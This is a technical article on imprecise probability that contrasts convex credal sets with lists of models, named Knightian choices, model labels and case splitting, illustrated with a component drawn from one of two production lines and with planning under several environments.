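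Another option is to drop the rule that "x or x" is the same as x. Sets then become multisets, in which an item can occur more than once. *From Multisets over Distributions to Distributions over Multisets* (2021) describes how these combine with probability. A multiset of two distributions becomes one distribution over multisets of two results. For A and B, the probability is 0.09 for two faults, 0.82 for exactly one, and 0.09 for none. This calculation is right if both lines have made a part, but the engineer has one part and wants to know about the line that made it. Multisets make more sense when the programmer controls the choice, as in *A Decision Procedure for Probabilistic Kleene Algebra with Angelic Nondeterminism* (2025).

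### One Knightian choice or two

Convex sets avoid the grouping problem, but they can fail to distinguish one Knightian choice from two. *Compositional imprecise probability* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2024) illustrates this with two short programs that each toss a fair coin and return red, green or blue.

In the shared program, a single Knightian choice applies to both results of the coin. If the choice is "true", the program returns red. If it is "false", the program returns green on heads and blue on tails. The possible distributions form a line segment from "certainly red" to "half green, half blue".

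In the separate program, heads leads to a Knightian choice between red and green, and tails leads to another between red and blue. There are four ways to settle the two choices. The last column of the table gives the expected value of a gamble that pays 1 on green and −1 on blue.

| Choice after heads | Choice after tails | Red | Green | Blue | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Red | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
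| Red | Blue | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| Green | Red | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Green | Blue | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

These four distributions are the corners of a parallelogram, and the shared program's segment is one of its diagonals. The gamble's expected value is 0 everywhere on the segment but ranges from −1/2 to 1/2 over the parallelogram.

Suppose a fair coin flip determines whether a part goes into the pump or the valve. Red means no fault, green means a fault in the pump, and blue means a fault in the valve. If one line supplies parts for both uses, the two kinds of fault are equally likely, so the gamble's expected value is 0. If the supplier chooses a line separately for each use, the expected value can be anything from −0.4 to 0.4.

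Both regions are convex, so upper expectations can distinguish the complete programs. The confusion arises when someone splits the shared program into parts and recombines them.

### How ordinary rules merge the two programs

Programmers rely on some simple rules to rearrange code. Liell-Cock and Staton use three of them:

- If neither of two steps uses the other's result, their order doesn't matter.
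- A step whose result nobody uses can be added or deleted.
- If both branches of an "if" begin with the same step, that step can move in front of the "if", and the reverse.

They then turn the shared program into the separate one:

1. Start with the shared program, which makes a Knightian choice x, tosses the coin and then branches.
2. Swap the first two steps, so that the coin comes first.
3. Move the choice x into both branches.
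4. In the tails branch, rename x as y.
5. Add an unused choice y to the heads branch and an unused choice x to the tails branch.
6. Move both choices in front of the "if".
7. Move them in front of the coin toss. The program now has two Knightian choices, one for each branch.

The programs are therefore equal in any theory that satisfies all three rules. Convex sets distinguish the programs only by violating the rule about order. The swap in step 2 already enlarges the segment to the parallelogram, because a Knightian choice made after the coin toss can depend on the result.

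Gürtler and Kaminski give another example of this effect. A program makes a Knightian choice between "true" and "false", tosses a coin that gives "true" with probability 2/3, and checks whether the two agree. If the Knightian choice comes first, the probability of agreement is between 1/3 and 2/3. If the coin comes first, the probability can be anything from 0 to 1.

This is sometimes what a modeller wants. In Gürtler and Kaminski's main example, a vehicle crosses a runway and can choose to move slowly or fast at each step, depending on where it is. A plane's sensor has detected the vehicle before the runway, then on it, then beyond it. noDice computes that the probability that the vehicle is still on the runway is at most about 3.6%, whatever strategy the vehicle uses. A single choice of speed for the whole crossing would leave out strategies that the vehicle could use. But letting the choice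 depend on the coin is wrong for the component, because the supplier had already made that choice.

If one also assumes that the order of the options doesn't matter, the situation is even worse. With + for a fair coin toss, Liell-Cock and Staton derive

x or y = (x or y) + (x or y) = (x or y) + (y or x) = (x + y) or (y + x) = (x + y) or (x + y) = x + y.

A Knightian choice would then be the same as a fair coin. The third equality is the *interchange law*, (s or t) + (u or v) = (s + u) or (t + v), which treats the two Knightian choices on the left as one. The interchange law does not hold for convex sets, indexed valuations or multisets, so all three keep Knightian choices distinct from fair coins.

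### Naming the choices

Step 3 of the derivation leaves a Knightian choice in each branch, and nothing in the program shows whether they are one choice or two. Liell-Cock and Staton solve this by giving each Knightian choice a name. Both branches of the shared program use the choice named a₁, while the separate program uses a₁ in one branch and a₂ in the other. Changing the variable x to y in step 4 doesn't change the name of the choice, so the derivation can no longer turn one choice into two.

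Names also prevent the collapse into a fair coin. Swapping the two options of a named choice swaps "true" and "false" everywhere that name occurs, so we can't swap them in only one branch.

| Approach | A coin toss between identical things changes nothing | A Knightian choice between identical things changes nothing | Interchange law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex sets | Yes | Yes | No |
| Indexed valuations | No | Yes | No |
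| Multisets | Yes | No | No |
| Named choices | Yes | Yes | Yes, when the names match |

A program with named choices is a table with one distribution for each combination of choices. With k yes-or-no choices, the table has 2^k entries, so the shared program, which has one choice, has two entries, and the separate program, which has two choices, has four. For a test of the component, the entries are the fault probabilities 0.1 and 0.9. Mixtures appear only when someone takes the convex hull of the finished table's entries to read the table as a set of models.

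Liell-Cock and Staton state their results in terms of *Markov categories*. A Markov category is a system of processes with possibly random outputs. Processes can run in sequence or side by side, and their outputs can be copied or discarded. One can draw a model as boxes joined by wires, where the order of unconnected boxes doesn't matter and a box whose outputs are all discarded can be removed. Liell-Cock and Staton give each process a *grade* that records the Knightian choices it uses. Joining two processes combines their grades.

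### What the names guarantee

The first theorem compares two ways of calculating the possible results of a program made of two parts. The first method joins the parts with their names and then reads the result as a convex set. The second turns each part into convex sets before joining them. The first method always gives a subset of what the second gives, so its bounds are at least as tight. For the shared program, the first method gives the segment and the second gives the parallelogram.

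The proof shows that the extra models arise because, when convex sets are joined, the later part can settle its Knightian choices differently for each result of the earlier part. With ten intermediate results and one yes-or-no choice, there are 2^10, or 1,024, ways to settle it. If the choice is named, it is settled the same way for every result, so there are only two. A step-by-step summary causes the same kind of loss in planning.

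Tighter bounds are useful only if the choices are named correctly. If the pump and valve parts come from separately chosen lines but the engineer gives both choices the same name, the calculated value of the gamble is 0, although the true value could be as high as 0.4. If both parts come from the same line but the engineer uses two names, the bounds of −0.4 and 0.4 are too wide but still valid, because two separate choices can always turn out the same. When a safety argument needs an upper bound and nobody knows whether two choices are linked, using separate names is the cautious option.

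The second theorem, on maximality, shows that the detail in the tables is necessary. For example, two programs might test the component. In one, "true" means line A and "false" means line B. In the other, the meanings are reversed. Taken alone, both have fault probabilities from 0.1 to 0.9, but this does not make them equal.

We can put each program inside a larger one that tosses a fair coin. On heads it reports the test result, and on tails it reports whether the Knightian choice was "true" or "false". The probability that the report is "fault" or "true" is as follows.

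| Meaning of "true" | If the choice is "true" | If the choice is "false" | Upper probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line A | 0.05 + 0.50 = 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Line B | 0.45 + 0.50 = 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Two programs with the same bounds have produced different bounds inside the same larger program. Liell-Cock and Staton prove that a larger program of this kind can expose any difference between two tables with the same grade. Reporting the choice on tails makes every entry a separate corner of the hull, including entries that the hull would otherwise hide. Treating any more programs as equal would therefore either equate different convex sets or break one of the rules for rearranging programs.

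One could also treat two programs as equal whenever relabelling the choices turns one into the other. If the relabelling can depend on the program's input, the rule about order fails. If it can't, the rule about moving a step out of both branches fails.

### Software and remaining limits

*Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2026) turns the theory into a small programming language. The language rejects a program before it runs if two successive steps use the same name, because this could mean either using one result twice or drawing again from the same unknown source. An engineer who wants to test two parts from one production line has to choose the line once, under one name, and then make two random draws. To reuse a piece of code with fresh choices, the engineer adds a tag that changes all the names in it.

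A named choice can also have no effect on the result. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, and the host opens another door with a goat behind it. If the car is behind the contestant's door, the host can open either of the other two, and the host's preference is unknown. Liell-Cock and Staton treat this as a named choice and find that switching doors wins with probability exactly 2/3, whatever the host's preference.

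Computing exact answers can take a long time because the software calculates the probabilities for every combination of the named choices. With 20 yes-or-no choices, that requires more than a million passes. No method is likely to avoid exponential growth in general, because computing tight bounds is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a difficult puzzle. A faster method calculates with intervals in a single pass, but it ignores the names and so doesn't track which branches share a choice. For the shared program with stakes of 10 on green and blue, it gives bounds of −5 and 5, while the exact value is 0.

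Observations cause a separate difficulty, which Gürtler and Kaminski illustrate with a program that discards every run in which a check fails. Half the time there is no check, and the program returns "true" with probability 3/4. Otherwise there is a Knightian choice between two blocks. One passes its check with probability 1/2 and then returns "true" with probability 1/2. The other passes its check with probability 1/20 and then returns "true" with probability 1/20.

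On its own, the first block gives "true" a probability of 0.5, and the second gives it 0.05. In the whole program, the second block gives about 0.72 and the first 0.67, because the second fails its check so often that most of the remaining runs come from the other half of the program. The best choice for one part can therefore be wrong for the whole program. Liell-Cock and Staton's software avoids this error by fixing the names for the entire program before it adjusts the probabilities for what was observed.

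In *Graded String Diagrams with Applications in Probabilistic Reasoning*, Sarkis and Zanasi (2025) draw each named choice as an extra wire in a diagram. They give a complete set of equations for models built from yes-or-no values, which means that if two diagrams represent the same table, one can be turned into the other using those equations alone.

Liell-Cock and Staton's theorems cover only finitely many outcomes and programs without loops, since a loop could make an unlimited number of Knightian choices. The tables keep A and B separate while someone is building a model, but the finished model is still read as a convex set, which again hides whether the table included a third line with fault probability 0.5.

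## Choosing a representation that keeps the alternatives apart

An engineer who needs to know whether the supplier has a third line has to keep more than the hull. An engineer who needs only the largest expected repair bill can discard the list of models. The following procedure finds the cheapest representation for a given purpose:

1. Write down the models and the question, and decide whether mixtures of the models are also candidates.
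2. Apply the convexity test. If the question passes, use the hull.
3. Ask whether one model governs the whole run. If so, a step-by-step summary can prove a plan safe but can't prove it unsafe.
4. If the hull won't do, take the cheapest representation that preserves the answer.

Sometimes a mixture of the listed distributions could itself be the true distribution. *Structured Credal Learning* (2026) considers data that depend on an environment, such as a hospital, and on a labeller, such as an expert who annotates medical images. If each environment-labeller pair occurs with a fixed but unknown probability, any mixture of the listed distributions could have generated the data, so the convex hull is the right set. It would also be the right set if the supplier drew each part at random from the two lines in an unknown proportion, but not if the whole batch came from a single line.

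For questions that pass the convexity test, the hull is usually easy to compute with as well as correct. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026), for example, chooses convex sets so that it can use linear programming to determine which actions are admissible.

An even cruder summary can take less computation. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) compares the hull of several predictions with a box, which keeps only the lowest and highest probability of each outcome. The amount of computation needed to find the highest entropy in the box doesn't depend on the number of predictions, but for the hull it becomes large when there are many. The box contains the hull, so its upper bounds are valid but may be looser. With only two outcomes, as for the component, the box and the hull are the same.

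### Case splitting

Case splitting means calculating a separate upper expectation for each alternative and checking the claim in each case. To show that the variance of a test result is at most 0.1, the engineer calculates that it is 0.09 under each of A and B, which proves the claim. The hull's variance of 0.25 does not arise because the engineer never mixes the cases. The same method works for entropy, independence and gaps between candidates.

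An alternative can itself be a credal set. Suppose the fault probability varies from part to part, between 0.05 and 0.15 on line A and between 0.85 and 0.95 on line B. The candidates now include mixtures within a line but not across lines. On either line, the variance of a single test is at most 0.1275, and the majority result from testing five parts misidentifies the line less than 3% of the time. Neither bound would follow from a single interval from 0.05 to 0.95.

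The engineer must check the same plan in every case. A bet on no fault is worth 0.9 under A, and a bet on a fault is worth 0.9 under B, but before any testing, no single way of betting guarantees more than 0.5. Finding a good plan for each case helps only if the engineer will learn which case is true before acting.

The cases also need a common scale. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* warns that if several experts supply the models and one uses larger rewards than the others, the resulting plan may be biased towards that expert's model.

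### Adding a model label

A *model label* is a variable that records which model is true. Adding it to the outcome splits "fault" into "fault, from line A" and "fault, from line B", and splits "no fault" the same way. Model A gives all its probability to outcomes labelled A, and model B to those labelled B. The engineer then takes upper expectations of gambles that may depend on the label.

This turns the variance within a line into an ordinary gamble. With X equal to 1 for a fault and 0 otherwise, let G be (X − 0.1)² if the label is A and (X − 0.9)² if it is B. Then

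E_A(G) = 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09,

and E_B(G) is also 0.09. A mixture with weight w on B gives (1−w) × 0.09 + w × 0.09, which is again 0.09. The upper expectation of G over the whole hull is therefore 0.09 instead of 0.25. Without the label, no fixed gamble could do this, because the mean to subtract is different under each model. The even mixture still has a total variance of 0.25, but the label separates out the 0.16 that comes from not knowing the line.

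Entropy works the same way. Let the gamble be −log₂ of the probability that the labelled model gives to the observed result. Its expected value is 0.47 bits under A, B and every mixture of them. The even mixture has an entropy of 1 bit, and the remaining 0.53 bits measure how much one test reveals about the line. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) classifies this kind of difference as uncertainty about the model and notes that it equals the mutual information under logarithmic loss.

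Labels also let us recover models that the hull had hidden. If the list includes a third line, C, with fault probability 0.5, the event "the label is C" has upper probability 1; if not, there is no such label. No mixture of the other models gives any probability to outcomes labelled C, so model C is an extreme point of the labelled hull. Upper expectations over labelled outcomes therefore determine a finite list exactly. However, labelling n models multiplies the number of outcomes by n.

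The label also gives the right answer in the earlier problem, where the engineer could pay 2 for records that identify the line. Buying the records and choosing the matching bin costs 2 + 1 = 3 under either label and under every mixture, so it beats scrapping the part for 4. Without the records, the engineer can't see the label, so no plan may depend on it.

For the same reason, the label alone doesn't change which options are E-admissible when their payoffs depend only on the test result. With weight w on B, such an option is worth (1−w) times its value under A plus w times its value under B, as before. In the menu with two bets and a certain payment of 0.6, the certain payment is still the best option when w is between 3/8 and 5/8, so it is still E-admissible over the labelled hull. To rule it out, the engineer has to require that w be 0 or 1, which isn't a convex condition, and so has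 to apply E-admissibility to the list itself.

### Keeping the label fixed over time

In a problem with many steps, the label helps only if it stays the same throughout. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* adds the environment to the state, where no transition changes it and the agent can't observe it directly. The best guaranteed value is then provably the same as for the original list of environments, even though the adversary can choose any initial probabilities for them.

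If the adversary could change the label at every step, we would be back to the step-by-step summary. *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (2025) avoids this by having the adversary choose once, at the start.

A fixed label makes planning slower. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* tests this on problems in which an agent looks for good rocks on a grid. Compared with solving the environments separately, planning for them together took about 2 to 5 times as long with two environments, 5 to 18 times as long with three, and 65 times as long with four. But the guaranteed reward was close to what an agent could earn if it knew the environment, and far above the worst result of assuming the wrong one.

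Brice and colleagues use a faster method that keeps a separate belief about the current state for each environment, without weighting the environments, and deletes an environment when an observation rules it out. It computes each plan's expected payoff in each environment, and drops a plan if another does at least as well in all of them. The method solved a rock problem with 35 environments and five steps in 13 minutes, but the longest problem it solved had only seven steps.

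### Other representations

Case splitting and labels suit a finished model with a short list of alternatives. The other remedies preserve different information.

| Representation | What it preserves | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| List of models | Exactly which models are candidates | One calculation per model, and results that can depend on the order in which someone joins the parts |
| Class of credal sets | The difference between alternatives, with unspecified behaviour inside each | One upper expectation per set, and learning or planning that can be NP-hard |
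| Choice functions | The claim that one of several options is better, without saying which | Infinitely many menus or, with finite evidence, many linear programs |
| Named choices | Whether two parts of a model share a Knightian choice | One distribution for each combination of choices, and renaming to avoid clashes |

Kosoy and Pathak contrast their robust bandits, which use a class of credal sets, with smoothed online learning, where an adversary also picks from a credal set but the learner knows that set in advance.

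### When there are too many cases

If a machine has k components and the supplier chooses between two lines separately for each, there are 2^k models. Ten components give 1,024 models, and thirty give more than a billion.

Many questions don't require checking every combination of lines. For the total repair bill of twenty components, the engineer can find the worse line for each component separately, which takes 40 calculations instead of a million and gives 20 × 90 = 1,800. To find how likely the machine is to fail, the engineer needs only the case where every component comes from line B, provided that a higher fault probability in any component never makes failure less likely. If the components are interchangeable, only the number from line B matters, which leaves 21 cases.

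Cases can also coincide or lie inside the hull of the others. *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely (Functional Pearl)* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2026) describes a robot that crosses a road in two moves, each of which succeeds with probability between 0.6 and 0.9. The four extreme cases give only three different distributions for its final position. If the robot can also move backwards, there are 16 cases, but the hull has only six corners.

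For larger programs they suggest following the gradient of the expected score instead of checking every case. A gradient search is worth checking by enumeration when the problem is small. In the second version, the robot scores 10 for reaching the far side and −10 for stopping in the middle. On each move it goes forward with probability 0.5 to 0.8, and if it doesn't go forward, it goes back with probability 0 to 0.2. The lowest expected score is −2.5, when the robot goes forward as rarely as possible and never goes back. (Liell-Cock and Staton print 4.5, which is higher than the score in any of the 16 cases.)

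A step-by-step summary can settle many cases at once. Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues (2024), in *Policies Grow on Trees*, use one to decide which cases need splitting. Their goal is to reach a target with at least a required probability, and the method has three parts:

- An adversary chooses the model anew at every step. If some plan still succeeds, it succeeds for every model in the family.
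- If no plan does, a helper chooses the models instead. If every plan still fails, no model in the family has a successful plan.
- If neither test gives an answer, the method splits the family in two and starts again on each part.

The method needs at most n splits for n models. In one benchmark, it took less than half an hour to find 246 plans that together cover 94 million models. Checking the models one by one covered 3.7% of them in 24 hours. Building one large model that contains every member of the family, which amounts to adding a label, ran out of memory on 8 of the 15 benchmarks.

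These plans suit an agent that will know its environment, such as a delivery robot that scans a room for chairs before choosing a route. The method does badly when one plan works in every environment but an adversary can defeat it by switching between them. In one benchmark, the robot must bring coffee to four desks whose positions vary. A plan that visits every cell of the room always works if the desks stay put, but a changing adversary can keep moving a desk away from the robot. The method therefore split the family into its 6,561 individual members, which took about five times as long as checking them one by one.

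### Approximating a nonconvex set

A list can also be infinite, as when the fault probability may be any value that is at most 0.2 or at least 0.8. *Finite Approximations To Coherent Choice* (Troffaes, 2007) examines how well a finite list can replace such a set, without assuming that the set is convex or closed.

The approximation groups the states into finitely many cells, so that each payoff is off by at most a fraction ε of its range. It then replaces each model with one from a list whose cell probabilities differ from the original's by at most δ in total. An option is γ-optimal if, under at least one model, it falls short of the best option by at most γ times the largest payoff range. For small ε and δ, every E-admissible option in the original problem is about 2(ε + δ)-optimal in the approximate one. Every option that is about 2(ε + δ)-optimal in the approximate problem is about 4(ε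 + δ)-optimal in the original.

For the component, the two outcomes need no grouping, so ε is 0, and 22 models are enough for δ = 0.1 by Troffaes's bound. The tolerance is then 0.2. The certain payment of 0.6 falls 0.3 short of the better bet under both A and B, so it stays rejected. If δ were 0.15, the tolerance would be 0.3 and the payment would become acceptable again, as it is for the hull, so a coarse approximation can lose the distinction that the list was meant to preserve.

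The number of models grows quickly with the number of cells. For δ = 0.1, the bound is about 13,000 models with four cells and more than 6 billion with eight. The number of cells can grow exponentially with the number of options: for ε = 0.1, the bound is 121 cells with two options and 14,641 with four. Troffaes calls this result "quite depressing", but notes that these are only upper bounds and that many problems have additional structure that may allow much lower ones. Maximality takes less computation because it requires approximating only the extreme points of the closed convex hull.

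Troffaes also suggests drawing models at random from the set, finding the best options under each, and collecting the results. Any option found this way is E-admissible, but the search can miss other E-admissible options. If the certain payment were 0.5 and the set were the whole hull, the payment would be best only at a fault probability of exactly 0.5, which a random draw would almost never hit.

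### Computing which options are E-admissible

For a finite list of models, it is enough to calculate every option's expected value under each model and note which options have the highest value. For a convex set, *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) recommends finding the maximal options first and then solving one linear program for each, since every E-admissible option is also maximal. A union of convex sets requires a linear program for each combination of option and set.

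Sometimes the evidence is a person's past choices rather than a list of models. *Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices*, by Decadt, Erreygers and colleagues, shows how to calculate what those choices imply. Suppose the engineer has rejected a guaranteed 0.6 from the menu with the two bets. One of the bets must then be worth more than 0.6, so the fault probability is either above 0.6 or below 0.4. A guaranteed 0.55 would be best only if the probability were between 0.45 and 0.55, so the engineer should reject that too. The evidence doesn't rule out a guaranteed 0.65, which could still be best if the probability were, for example, 0.62.

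In general, each rejected option must be worse than at least one option the person kept. The algorithm picks one better kept option for each rejected one, then checks whether any distribution satisfies the resulting linear inequalities while making the new option best. It repeats this for every possible combination of picks. Linear programming doesn't directly handle strict inequalities like these, so the algorithm no longer requires probabilities to add up to 1 and instead requires a margin of at least 1, which any positive margin can reach by scaling.

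Ten rejections, each with two possible better options, can lead to up to 1,024 linear problems for every new option. If each rejection has only one possible better option, a single problem is enough. *Inference with Choice Functions Made Practical* (2020) gives methods for reducing the evidence before the calculation.

An example with three outcomes shows why the algorithm must keep the pieces separate. The choices imply, among other things, that the third outcome has probability below 0.3 or the second has probability below 0.2. A new menu contains an option that always pays 0, which is best only if the second outcome has probability at least 1/4 and the third at least 1/3. No compatible distribution meets both conditions, so E-admissibility rejects this option. (The paper's last line reports that it is kept and another is rejected, which contradicts the paper's own argument.) But (0.42,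 0.19, 0.39) and (0.31, 0.40, 0.29) are compatible with the choices, and the option that pays 0 is best under their even mixture, (0.365, 0.295, 0.34). Taking the convex hull before applying E-admissibility would therefore make the option acceptable.

### Signs that a summary has lost something

A program that calculates a bound should also report which model attains it. If that model isn't on the list, the bound may be the solution to a different problem. For example, the component's upper variance of 0.25 comes from a fault probability of 0.5, which neither line has.

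*Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) proves that the value of a piece of information can likewise be higher at a model that isn't an extreme point than at any extreme point. Suppose a perfect inspection shows whether a part is faulty before the engineer chooses a bin, and the wrong bin costs 10. The inspection saves 1 on average under A and under B, but 5 at a fault probability of 0.5. The 5 is meaningful for an engineer who doesn't know the line, because the inspection lowers the best guaranteed cost from 5 to 0. But it greatly overstates what the inspection is worth to an engineer who does know. If one option is best under every model before the information arrives, the value of information is convex in the model, so its maximum is reached at an extreme point.

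A plan that never gathers information is also suspicious. One check is to make the tests free. If tests of earlier parts still don't affect what the engineer does with the next one, the summary may let the line change between tests, or the update may discard the evidence about which line the parts come from. The plan is correct if the supplier can change lines at any time.

The last sign is data that fit the hull but none of the listed models, like the earlier series in which half the parts were faulty. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* notes that an average of several hypotheses can be a valid distribution and still lie outside a nonconvex class. Even a short series can reveal the problem, since the probability of 10 faults in 20 parts is about 0.18 if each part independently has a fault with probability 0.5, but only about 6 in a million under A or B.
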